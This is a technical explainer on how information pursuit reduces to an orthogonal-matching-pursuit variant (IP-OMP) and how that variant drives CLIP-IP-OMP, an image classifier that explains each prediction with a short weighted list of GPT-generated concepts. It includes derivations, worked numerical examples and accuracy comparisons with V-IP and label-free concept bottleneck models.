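# René Vidal's information-maximization view of orthogonal matching pursuit and its use in explainable AI

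## Two greedy algorithms and the cost of asking informative questions

Information pursuit (IP) identifies something unknown by asking questions about it, always choosing the question whose answer should reveal the most, given the answers so far. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which comes from the separate field of signal processing, rebuilds a signal from a few vectors chosen from a large set. In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal proved that for one particular choice of questions and target, IP becomes OMP except for a normalising factor. That choice involves a random Gaussian vector, which is used only for the proof and is not an assumption about how images are distributed. Because OMP needs much less computation than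 IP, the researchers then used the resulting variant of OMP to build an image classifier that explains each prediction with a short weighted list of verbal concepts.

### The case for models that are interpretable by design

Most methods for explaining a neural network are post hoc, meaning that they fit an explanation to the output of a network that has already been trained. They often produce an attribution map, which marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. In *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025, Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal acknowledged that these methods can explain a network without retraining it or reducing its accuracy, but objected that the explanation may not match what the network computed.

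The evidence for that objection is fairly damaging. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022), which Vidal co-wrote, cites Adebayo and colleagues' finding that several popular attribution methods behave much like edge detectors and are insensitive to the parameters of the network under study. An attribution map that stays the same when the parameters change can hardly explain what those parameters do. Other researchers had found such methods giving weight to irrelevant features, or had shown how to manipulate an explanation to hide a bias. Even an accurate map of pixels may be of little use to a physician, who wants a reason in medical terms.

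Vidal's alternative is to build the explanation into the prediction. In *Explainable AI via Semantic Information Pursuit*, a plenary talk in Waterloo, Ontario, Vidal (2023) described models that select a series of yes/no questions about the data from a set the user specifies beforehand. A birdwatcher might supply questions about beaks and plumage, and a doctor might supply questions about symptoms. The model predicts only from the answers, so the list of questions and answers shows everything the prediction is based on. In *Engineering Interpretable and Faithful AI Systems*, Vidal (2026) still presented IP as a framework that "replaces opaque reasoning with a sequence of informative, user-interpretable queries".

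The guarantee covers only the step from answers to label. If a trained network answers the questions, its own workings stay as opaque as before. The requirement that users choose the questions has also loosened, as Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), including Vidal, let training find the queries. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider field as split between people who think only models designed for explanation can be explained and people who think black boxes can be too. They disagree mainly about faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation is true to the model's behaviour.

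*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) argues that the debate still matters for language models that write out their reasoning. Their final answer depends on the original input as well as on the written steps, so the steps need not be what produced it. In a model of Vidal's kind, the input affects the answer only through the steps.

### Information pursuit

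In the game of twenty questions one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with as few questions as possible. Call the unknown target $Y$ and the input $X$. A query $q$ is a function of the input, and $q(X)$ is its answer. The value of a query is the mutual information between its answer and the target,

$$I(q(X);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid q(X)),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, here in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Mutual information is thus the average drop in uncertainty about the target from learning the answer.

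If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of 200 species, the initial uncertainty is $\ln 200$, about 5.3 nats. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Is the bird in the image a Blue Jay?" A yes would identify the species, but the answer is nearly always no, so the question gains only about 0.03 nats on average. A question that splits the species into two equal halves gains $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, so good players ask about size or colour before they name a bird.

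IP applies this reasoning at every turn:

$$q_1 = \arg\max_{q} I(q(X);Y), \qquad q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q} I(q(X);Y \mid \text{history}).$$

The history is the event that the input gives exactly the $k$ answers observed so far. Conditioning on it keeps the procedure from asking redundant questions. As Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues (2017) note in *Information Pursuit*, nobody who has just learned that a picture contains a skyscraper would ask whether it shows an urban scene. They add that the answer to a good question is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the truth. The first query has no history, so it is the same for every input.

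The procedure stops when the posterior, the probability distribution over targets given the answers, is sharply peaked. In practice, the user sets a threshold for the probability of the most likely label or for the information left in the remaining queries, or limits the number of questions. The procedure then predicts the most probable label.

IP is greedy, choosing the best next question without planning ahead. Finding the strategy with the fewest questions on average is NP-complete, so an exact solution is impractical for all but small problems. *Twenty questions with noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) proves that a greedy policy is optimal over the whole game when searching for a hidden location with unreliable answers. *Interpretable by Design* gives a narrower result for the general case. If every yes/no question whose answer the label determines is available, IP needs on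 average at most one question more than the entropy of the label in bits. Real query sets contain only a tiny fraction of these questions, and the paper describes a guarantee for such sets as an open problem.

The method is older than its use for explanation. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced it in 1996 as "active testing", in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*. Their questions were filters matched to short segments of road, and each result determined where in the image to look next. Given a starting point and a direction, the program followed highways in southern France for about a hundred kilometres without manual help. Others adapted it to find faces and track instruments during eye surgery. In 2017 Jahangiri and colleagues, including Geman and Vidal, applied it to photographs of dining tables under the name "information pursuit". Their questions were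 classifiers that detected plates, glasses, bottles and utensils in parts of the image.

Until then, the purpose of asking few questions was to save work. *Interpretable by Design*, again with Geman as a co-author, used the same algorithm but treated the chain of questions and answers as the explanation. Short chains now mattered because people have to read them. When sorting HuffPost news items by topic, however, the method needed about 199 queries on average, which makes a complete explanation but one that few people would read through.

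### What an informative question costs

The selection rule is simple to write down but hard to evaluate. To compute the mutual information, IP needs the joint distribution of answers and labels among all inputs that share the current history. Estimating this distribution by counting examples in a data set soon fails. Thirty yes/no questions allow about a billion histories, so after a few dozen answers there may be no training example that matches them all. Earlier implementations avoided this problem by assuming that the answers are independent given the label. For birds, that would mean that within a species, wing colour carries no information about back colour.

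*Interpretable by Design* replaced the assumption with a weaker one. The authors trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that models data through a few hidden variables, and assumed independence only given the label and those hidden variables. But the hidden variables must fit the history, which changes with each answer, so the program had to draw a new series of random samples at every step and use them to estimate the mutual information for every candidate query. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported that this method would take weeks to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set with small overlapping patches of pixels as queries.

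Their remedy, variational information pursuit (V-IP), does without the generative model. IP needs only to know which query comes next, and a network can learn that directly. V-IP trains two networks together. The querier receives a history $S$ and returns a query $q$; the classifier receives the history plus the new answer and returns a probability for each label. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,\hat P(Y \mid q(X), S)\big),$$

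where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from those that the full input would justify.

For a fixed history $s$ and an exact classifier, the average divergence equals $I(X;Y \mid s) - I(q(X);Y \mid s)$, which is the information about $Y$ in the whole input minus the information in the one answer. The querier affects only the second term, so it minimizes the divergence by choosing the query that makes this term largest, which is the query IP would select. The optimal pair of networks provably follows IP's rule for every history that has a positive probability in training.

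That condition again demands heavy computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the size of the query set. SymCAT-200, a medical diagnosis data set, has 326 symptoms to ask about, so a history could contain any of some $10^{98}$ sets of questions, not counting the answers. Ideally, training would use only the histories that IP generates, but generating them requires the querier that the training is supposed to produce. Training therefore starts with random histories and then shifts to those that the current querier generates. V-IP ran 10 to 100 times faster than the generative version, but it requires training a deep network for each query set, and that training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories.

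The difficulty remains with large language models. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had one language model play twenty questions against another and estimated the first model's uncertainty from its output probabilities. The estimate should have fallen as answers came in, but it stayed almost flat because the probabilities were badly calibrated. As a result, the model chose worse questions.

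### Sparse coding and orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP belongs to sparse coding, which starts from a signal $x$, a list of $m$ numbers, and a dictionary $D$ of $n$ vectors called atoms, with $n$ at least as large as $m$. The task is to rebuild the signal from as few atoms as possible:

$$\min_{\beta} \|\beta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = D\beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the sparse code, the list of weights on the atoms, and $\|\beta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. This problem is also NP-hard. OMP, which Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad described in 1993, is a greedy heuristic for solving it.

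Orthogonal matching pursuit first scales all atoms to length one. It tracks the residual, the part of the signal that the chosen atoms do not yet reproduce. At the start, the residual is the whole signal. In each round, the algorithm picks the atom whose dot product with the residual is largest in absolute value, refits the weights of all chosen atoms by least squares, and subtracts their weighted sum from the original signal to get the next residual. It stops after a set number of rounds or once the residual is small enough.

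A small example shows why refitting matters. Let the signal be (3, 1) and the atoms $a$ = (1, 0), $b$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = (−0.8, 0.6). The dot products with the signal are 3, 2.6 and −1.8, so OMP picks $a$ with weight 3, which leaves the residual (0, 1). The dot products with this residual are 0, 0.8 and 0.6, so OMP picks $b$ next. Least squares now gives $b$ the weight 1.25 and cuts the weight of $a$ from 3 to 2.25, because $b$ has a component along $a$. The residual is now zero, so the algorithm stops.

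The zero in the second round occurs because each refit leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom. OMP therefore gains nothing by picking the same atom again, just as IP gains no information by repeating an answered question. OMP needs only dot products and small least-squares problems, with no probability distribution to learn.

Applying OMP to photographs and verbal concepts requires images and words in the same vector space, which CLIP provides. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on a large collection of images with matching texts. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector is high when the image and text match. The text vectors of concepts such as "stripes" can then serve as atoms, and the image vector as the signal.

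The concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the established alternative for explaining images through concepts. A network first scores an image on a fixed list of concepts (horns, fur, wings), and a linear layer then predicts the class from the scores. In its original form, the model needs images with every concept labelled by hand. For CUB-200, a standard collection of bird photographs, that meant labelling 312 attributes on each of 11,788 images. In their tutorial, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also complain that a linear layer limits what the model can express, that many users do not want coefficients as explanations, and that all images of a class get the same explanation. The first two complaints apply equally to the classifier in the 2023 paper, which also ends in a linear layer, but the third does not, because OMP picks different atoms for different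 images.

### Random variables and a fixed signal

IP and OMP both look for a short description one greedy step at a time, correcting for what they have already chosen. But IP relies on mutual information, which is defined for random variables, while OMP works on a single fixed, nonrandom signal. This difference makes it hard to treat either algorithm as a special case of the other.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain why treating the signal itself as random, the natural way around this problem, does not turn IP into OMP. Suppose the target is a random signal, for example a sparse combination of atoms with random weights plus some noise, and each query returns the signal's dot product with one atom. IP chooses its first query from the distribution alone, before it has seen any particular signal, so it always starts with the same atom, whereas OMP's first atom depends on the signal it is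 given. Deriving OMP from IP therefore requires a source of randomness other than the signal.

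## How information pursuit becomes almost the same as orthogonal matching pursuit

If the target were a random signal, IP would choose the same first atom for every signal, because mutual information is an average over all possible signals. Deriving OMP from IP therefore requires defining the queries or the target in terms of the given signal.

### A fixed signal and a random vector

Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the signal $x$ and all the atoms fixed, and introduced a random vector $Z$ whose $m$ coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The query for atom $d$ is $\langle d, Z\rangle$, and the target is $\langle x, Z\rangle$. Each game uses one sample $z_0$ of $Z$, so the answer to the query for $d$ is $\langle d, z_0\rangle$, and IP has to predict $\langle x, z_0\rangle$. The idea came from sliced mutual information, a measure of dependence that projects two random variables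 onto random directions and averages the mutual information between the projections.

Predicting one number, the target, can serve to reconstruct a whole vector because $Z$ is equally likely to point in any direction. If the chosen atoms miss part of the signal $x$, part of the target stays unpredictable, so IP can predict the target with certainty only if its atoms together reproduce $x$.

In this construction, the variable $\langle d, Z\rangle$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\|d\|^2$, and its covariance with $\langle x, Z\rangle$ is the dot product $\langle d, x\rangle$. The correlation between a query and the target is therefore the cosine of the angle between the atom and the signal. These projections are jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted sum of them is also normal, so their variances and covariances determine every entropy that IP needs.

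The Gaussian vector has no other role, so photographs and their CLIP vectors may have any distribution. In *Aligning the Query Space*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian vector in the same way to select training examples for language models, and they also state that they do not assume their data are Gaussian. Their practical algorithm is further from IP because it replaces the information criterion with a bound that is easier to compute. The result is plain matching pursuit, an older relative of OMP that does not refit the earlier weights.

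### From remaining entropy to the choice of atom

Suppose IP has already asked about several atoms. Split the signal into $x = x_\parallel + x_\perp$, where $x_\parallel$ is the best reconstruction from those atoms and $x_\perp$ is the residual, which is perpendicular to all of them. The target splits the same way:

$$\langle x, Z\rangle = \langle x_\parallel, Z\rangle + \langle x_\perp, Z\rangle.$$

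IP can compute $\langle x_\parallel, Z\rangle$ exactly, because it is a weighted sum of answers IP already has. Those answers have zero covariance with $\langle x_\perp, Z\rangle$, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence, so they reveal nothing about it. What remains unknown is a normal variable with variance $\|x_\perp\|^2$. Its entropy is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,\|x_\perp\|^2\big).$$

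This is Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper, which derives it from the standard formula for conditioning Gaussian variables. The remaining entropy depends only on the squared length of the residual, so IP's rule of stopping when the entropy falls below a threshold becomes one of OMP's usual stopping rules, which is to stop when the residual is short enough. If the chosen atoms reproduce the signal completely, the variance is zero and the entropy is minus infinity (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative). The proof handles that case by adding a little independent noise to the target and taking the limit as the noise goes to zero.

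The choice of the next atom follows from the same formula. Let $d_\perp$ be the part of a candidate atom $d$ that is perpendicular to the atoms chosen so far, and let $r$ be the cosine of the angle between $d_\perp$ and the residual:

$$r = \frac{\langle d_\perp, x_\perp\rangle}{\|d_\perp\|\,\|x_\perp\|}.$$

Adding $d$ and refitting removes the component of the residual that lies along $d_\perp$. The squared length of the residual then falls from $\|x_\perp\|^2$ to $(1-r^2)\|x_\perp\|^2$. Subtracting the new entropy from the old gives the information gain,

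$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2).$$

The gain increases with $|r|$, so IP picks the atom with the largest $|r|$. This result is Theorem 1, and the selection rule is called IP-OMP. If the chosen atoms already reproduce a candidate, $d_\perp$ is zero. The rule skips that candidate because IP can work out the answer without asking. If $r$ is 1 or −1, the candidate completes the signal, the gain is infinite, and no further queries are needed.

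OMP ranks candidates by $|\langle d, x_\perp\rangle|$. This equals $|\langle d_\perp, x_\perp\rangle|$, because the residual has no component along the chosen atoms. The residual's length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The two algorithms therefore differ only in that IP-OMP divides by $\|d_\perp\|$.

OMP scales every atom to length one at the start, so the two rules agree in the first round. After that, projection shortens the atoms by different amounts, and OMP does not rescale them. An atom that closely resembles one already chosen loses most of its length, so OMP gives it a low score even if what remains points directly along the residual.

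### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, take the signal $x$ = (15, 3, 4) and the atoms $a$ = (1, 0, 0), $b$ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and $c$ = (0, 1, 0), all of length one. Their dot products with the signal are 15, 14.4 and 3, so both algorithms choose $a$. In terms of information, $a$ is worth about 1.15 nats, $b$ about 0.88 and $c$ about 0.02. The residual is now (0, 3, 4), with length 5, and the algorithms disagree about the next atom:

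| Candidate | Part perpendicular to $a$ | Dot product with residual | Cosine | Information gain | Squared error if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | (0, 0, 0.6) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.511 nats | 9 |
| $c$ | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.223 nats | 16 |

OMP selects $c$ because 3 is more than 2.4. IP-OMP selects $b$ because 0.8 is more than 0.6, and it ends the round with the smaller error. Because $b$ overlaps heavily with $a$, only 0.6 of its length remains once that overlap is removed, and this in effect lowers its score under OMP.

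Tohidi, Coutino and Gesbert (2025), in *Revisiting matching pursuit*, give a more extreme example of the same kind. Their signal is (1000, 10, 1), and one of their three atoms is nearly identical to the atom that both rules choose first. OMP then chooses the remaining atom over this near-duplicate, by a score of 1 to 0.9, and its residual is ten times as long as it would have been with the near-duplicate.

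### Recovering the sparse code

IP ends by predicting a single number, whereas sparse coding needs a list of weights. After $k$ questions, the posterior distribution of the target is normal and peaks at $\langle x_\parallel, z_0\rangle$, so IP predicts that value. The order in which IP picks atoms does not depend on $z_0$, so for a given signal the same prediction formula holds for every possible vector $z$ (Lemma 2).

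The formula can now be used to read off the reconstruction. If $z$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the prediction of the target is simply the $i$-th coordinate of $x_\parallel$. Going through all the positions gives the whole vector, and the weights that produce it are

$$\hat\beta_{\text{chosen}} = D_k^{\dagger}x, \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{others}} = 0,$$

where $D_k$ contains the $k$ chosen atoms and $D_k^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, the matrix that yields the least-squares weights. OMP computes its weights in the same way, so whenever the two algorithms choose the same atoms they return the same code.

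In the example, IP-OMP gives $a$ the weight 9.67 and $b$ the weight 6.67, which rebuilds the signal as (15, 0, 4). If the sample was $z_0$ = (0.5, −1, 2), the answers for $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 and 1.6. Their weighted sum predicts 15.5 for the target, whose true value is 12.5. The prediction is off by 3, which is one standard deviation by Lemma 1, because the squared error left after two atoms is 9.

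### An old algorithm with a new derivation

Choosing an atom multiplies the squared error by $1-r^2$, so the atom with the most information is also the one that leaves the smallest error after refitting. This selection rule has been in use for decades and is known in signal processing as orthogonal least squares. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, list other names for it, including forward selection in statistical regression, order recursive matching pursuit and optimized orthogonal matching pursuit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that others have rediscovered it many times, and explain that they coined "IP-OMP" to emphasise where their version came from. Their contribution here is therefore the derivation, and anything already proved about orthogonal least squares also applies to IP-OMP.

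Das and Kempe had already stated OMP for random variables in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), as a method for choosing variables that predict another variable. Each round adds the variable with the largest covariance with the residual. The 2023 construction leads directly from the geometric version to this statistical one, because the covariance of two Gaussian projections is the dot product of the underlying vectors. Its contribution is the step from covariance to mutual information, which links OMP to IP.

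Tohidi and colleagues derived the same algorithm differently, starting from submodularity, the property that each addition to a set brings less benefit the more the set already contains. If a function has this property and never decreases as the set grows, greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible value. They argued that the average drop in squared error over random signals is such a function, and when they replaced the average with the drop for a single signal, the greedy rule became orthogonal least squares. The argument depends on an assumption about the angles between signals and atoms, for example that all angles are equally likely, so the 63% bound is not guaranteed for every individual signal.

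Orthogonal least squares makes a better choice in each round than OMP, but it takes more computation. OMP solves one least-squares problem per round, to refit after it has chosen an atom. Orthogonal least squares in its basic form solves one for every atom not yet chosen, although implementations avoid much of this work by updating earlier results. Tohidi and colleagues estimate that their version takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as OMP to choose $K$ atoms.

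### How much the division matters

Both algorithms are greedy, so a smaller error in the next round does not guarantee a better set of atoms at the end. The usual test is to build a signal from a known code with $s$ atoms and check whether the algorithm finds exactly those atoms in $s$ rounds.

Joel Tropp found a worst-case condition for OMP to succeed. It uses the weighted sum of true atoms that best approximates each atom outside the true set. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every such outside atom, OMP recovers every signal built from the true set. Soussen and colleagues proved that the same condition guarantees success for orthogonal least squares. If the condition fails, some combination of the true atoms makes both algorithms choose a wrong atom in the first round, where their selection rules are the same. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues restate the result,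 IP-OMP recovers all signals on a given set of $s$ atoms within $s$ rounds if and only if OMP does.

This equivalence is weaker than it may sound. It concerns all the signals on a set taken together, so on a single signal one algorithm may succeed where the other fails, and Soussen and colleagues found that neither is uniformly better. It also assumes that the algorithm runs to the end, but stopping early is normal when the code has to serve as a short explanation. In the worked example, both algorithms reproduce the signal perfectly after three rounds, but after two rounds one has an error of 16 and the other an error of 9.

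Chattopadhyay and colleagues also ran simulations with dictionaries of 256 and 1,024 atoms whose directions were drawn at random. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of dictionary size, signal dimension and number of true atoms. In each trial they picked the true atoms at random, gave them random Gaussian weights, and ran both algorithms for as many rounds as there were true atoms. They counted a recovery as exact if the squared error of the code, divided by the code's squared length, was below $10^{-14}$.

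The two algorithms had almost the same success rates. Both did worse when the signals had fewer dimensions or the codes had more nonzero weights. Giving all the true atoms a weight of 1, which is known to be harder for OMP, lowered both success rates, but they stayed close. The errors were also nearly the same when the researchers added noise at expected signal-to-noise ratios from 5 decibels, where the signal has about three times the power of the noise, to 20 decibels, where it has a hundred times the power.

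However, random dictionaries are where we would expect the two methods to agree. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so projecting out a few of them shortens all the others by about the same small amount. Dividing by these nearly equal lengths hardly changes the ranking.

Orthogonal least squares and OMP differ more when atoms resemble one another. Soussen and colleagues made the atoms in random dictionaries more alike by adding a constant vector of varying size to each one, and asked how many correct choices an algorithm must make before the rest are guaranteed. With 40 true atoms out of 600 and no constant vector, both algorithms needed 30 to 34. With a moderate constant, orthogonal least squares reached its guarantee earlier than OMP. With a large one, OMP had no guarantee in 96% of trials even after 39 correct choices, whereas orthogonal least squares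 is certain to find the last atom if the true atoms and any one other atom are linearly independent.

They also constructed a dictionary of four atoms, two of them almost parallel, for which OMP never chooses the near-parallel pair in its first two rounds, whatever the signal. Once OMP has chosen one of the pair, so little is left of the other that a different atom always scores higher. Orthogonal least squares can choose that pair. Tohidi and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they estimated the directions from which radio signals reach a row of sensors, where neighbouring angles produce similar atoms. With 30 sensors and 100 candidate angles, the normalised rule fitted the signals better than OMP and located the sources more accurately. When they allowed at most one choice from each pair of adjacent angles, the normalised rule still fitted better, but the two methods had about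 the same errors in the angles.

A dictionary of verbal concepts is closer to these cases than to a random dictionary, because many concepts are near-synonyms or tend to occur together. The 2023 simulations are therefore weak evidence that the choice between OMP and IP-OMP makes no difference for images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did use IP-OMP in their classifier, but the reason they gave was its information-theoretic interpretation, not better performance.

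### A known signal and an unknown label

The theorem is exact for the game it describes, but that game differs from twenty questions, where the target is hidden from the person asking. Here, whoever chooses the queries must know the signal $x$ in full, because the information gain depends on the angle between each atom and the residual. Only the sample $z_0$ is hidden, and its value is of no interest.

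In ordinary IP, the best next question can depend on the answers so far. With Gaussian projections, the variance that remains after a set of questions is the same whatever the answers were, so IP-OMP can choose its whole sequence of atoms in advance, without drawing $z_0$ or computing any answers. Different signals still get different atoms, but only because each signal defines a different target.

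For explainable AI, the most important difference between IP-OMP and the earlier work on IP and V-IP is the target. The earlier methods targeted the class label, so they favored queries whose answers helped to tell the classes apart. In IP-OMP, the target is a projection of the image's own CLIP vector, and an atom is good if it helps to rebuild that vector. A concept may account for a large part of an image, such as the sky behind a bird, and still be useless for naming the species. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect IP-OMP to pick the same concepts as IP would with the label as its target. Because IP-OMP doesn't use the class to select concepts, predicting the class requires a separate classifier trained on the finished codes.

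## Classifying images from a short list of concepts

CLIP-IP-OMP, a classifier that Chattopadhyay and colleagues built in 2023, describes an image with a few concepts and predicts the class from that description alone. IP-OMP produces the description, and a linear layer makes the prediction.

### Building the dictionary

Chattopadhyay and colleagues took their concepts from a rival project, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), for which Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues had generated lists of concepts with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For each class in a data set, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail".

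The raw lists contained duplicates, irrelevant items and the class names themselves, so five filters pruned them. In one run for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts. The filters removed:

- 3 concepts longer than 30 characters
- 10 that nearly named a class, such as "a cat"
- 10 near-duplicates, such as "4 wheels" next to "four wheels"
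- 7 that CLIP hardly detected in the training images, such as "passengers"
- 5 that the rival model's own network could not learn to detect, such as "a coffee mug"

That left 142 concepts. GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, and the list that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 128. Their ImageNet list, which covers 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, has 4,523.

The filters make the model's explanations more useful to readers but hardly change its accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off all the filters for CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.26% to 86.56%, but the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car".

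Although IP-OMP ignores the class label when it chooses atoms, it chooses them from a list that GPT-3 wrote with the labels in view.

### Coding and classifying one image

The program scales the CLIP vectors of the concepts and the photograph to length one, then runs IP-OMP for a fixed number of rounds, which sets the explanation length. In their slides, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say this step assumes that an image's CLIP vector is a sparse combination of the concepts' text vectors, plus noise. They tested this assumption only indirectly, by measuring the classifier's accuracy. The noise must be considerable for the smaller dictionaries, because the version of CLIP they used produces vectors of 512 numbers, and 128 atoms cannot reproduce most vectors of that size, however many rounds IP-OMP runs.

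The linear layer then computes a score for each class $c$. Apart from any constant term, the score is

$$s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}\,\hat\beta_j,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ in the sparse code and $W_{cj}$ is the weight that the layer has learned for that concept and class. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. With nine concepts in the code, only nine terms of the sum differ from zero, so a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Each explanation shows two columns of numbers, the code weights and the classifier weights for the predicted class, and a concept's effect on the score is the product of the two.

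One ImageNet photograph shows a snow leopard, apparently in a zoo. After nine rounds, "spotted or striped fur", "a mottled gray and white coat" and "a cub" had positive code weights. So did "a fence" and "a cell", which Chattopadhyay and colleagues take to mean the cage. "A striped coat" and "a white throat" had negative code weights. The classifier weights for "snow leopard" were highest for the fur, the mottled coat and the cub, and smaller for the fence and the cell. The fence is part of the description but matters less to the prediction. If the layer had learned to recognise snow leopards by their cages, a reader would have seen a large classifier weight for "a cell".

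A concept with a negative code weight also counts in favour of the prediction if its classifier weight is negative, since the product of the two weights is positive. The two signs mostly agreed in this example. The researchers suggest that the absence of a striped coat and a white throat helped distinguish the snow leopard from other big cats.

In one wrong prediction, the classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. The positive concepts in its code were "a guitar case", "a small, handheld instrument", "music" and "equipment", none of which distinguishes the two kinds of guitar. Its second choice was "acoustic guitar", which is about what one would expect from a person given only that list.

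To summarize a whole class, the researchers averaged the codes of all its test images. The top concepts for "volcano" included "eruption" and "crater", but also "Peru" and "the Andes".

### The two rivals

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their classifier with V-IP and with the label-free concept bottleneck model, for which the concept lists were made. All three used the same concepts.

The label-free model removes the need to label concepts by hand, which had kept earlier bottleneck models to small data sets. It starts from an existing image network, the backbone, and adds a layer with one unit per concept. CLIP supplies the training signal. For concept $i$, let $q_i$ be the list of the unit's outputs over all training images and $p_i$ the list of CLIP's scores for the same concept and images. After both lists have been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training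 maximises

$$\mathrm{sim}(p_i,q_i) = \frac{\langle q_i^3,\,p_i^3\rangle}{\|q_i^3\|\,\|p_i^3\|},$$

with the cubes taken entry by entry. Cubing gives most influence to the images in which the concept is strongest. A final linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores, and a penalty on its weights leaves only 25 to 35 of them different from zero for each class.

Both classifiers end in a linear layer, but they are sparse in different places. CLIP-IP-OMP gives each image a short code and leaves the layer's weights unrestricted. The label-free model scores each image on every concept, but each class uses only about 30 of them. This makes the label-free model easier to inspect as a whole, because only 34,550 of the about 4.5 million weights in its ImageNet layer are nonzero. Oikarinen and colleagues used this sparsity to repair the model by hand, changing ten weights to correct 38 predictions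 while making 17 correct ones wrong.

V-IP used the same concepts as queries, and the answer to each query was the dot product of the concept's text vector with the image vector. Chan and colleagues had set up V-IP this way earlier in 2023, assuming that a high CLIP score indicates that the concept is present.

### Accuracy on five data sets

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places365 (scenes), ImageNet, and CUB-200 (birds). The table gives the 2023 accuracies of CLIP-IP-OMP for a short explanation and for one long enough that adding concepts barely improves accuracy, with the number of concepts in brackets. The last column gives the accuracies that Oikarinen and colleagues published for the label-free model.

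| Data set | Concepts in dictionary | CLIP-IP-OMP, short | CLIP-IP-OMP, long | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.6% (9) | 94% (30) | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 64% (about 10) | 71% (30) | 65.1% |
| Places365 | 2,207 | 45.5% (11) | 48% (30) | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 63% (9) | 70% (50) | 72.0% |
| CUB-200 | 208 | 43% (10) | 75% (155) | 74.3% |

On four of the five data sets, about ten concepts bring the classifier to within 7 percentage points of its best result. On CUB-200, the explanation is too long to call short, because the classifier needs 155 concepts, about three quarters of the dictionary, to reach 75%.

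Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that CLIP-IP-OMP had similar accuracy to the label-free model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, with much shorter explanations. The label-free model was slightly more accurate on ImageNet and much more accurate on CUB-200 at comparable lengths. However, the two methods define length differently. For CLIP-IP-OMP it is the number of concepts in one image's code, while for the label-free model it is the average number of non-zero weights per class, whether or not those concepts matter in a particular image. Oikarinen and colleagues show only the concepts that contribute most to a prediction, so a reader would usually see fewer than 30.

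The label-free model's published CIFAR results also use an older type of CLIP image encoder than CLIP-IP-OMP does. An ordinary, uninterpretable classifier built on that older encoder reaches 88.8% on CIFAR-10, below CLIP-IP-OMP's 91.6% with nine concepts, so much of the gap on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the encoder rather than from how the concepts are chosen. On CUB-200, the choice of backbone favors the label-free model. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, point out that its backbone was trained specifically on the birds in that dataset, whereas CLIP learned from general images.

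The comparison with V-IP is cleaner because both methods used the same CLIP vectors. CLIP-IP-OMP had the better trade-off between accuracy and length on CIFAR-10, Places365 and ImageNet. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-100, and V-IP was better on CUB-200.

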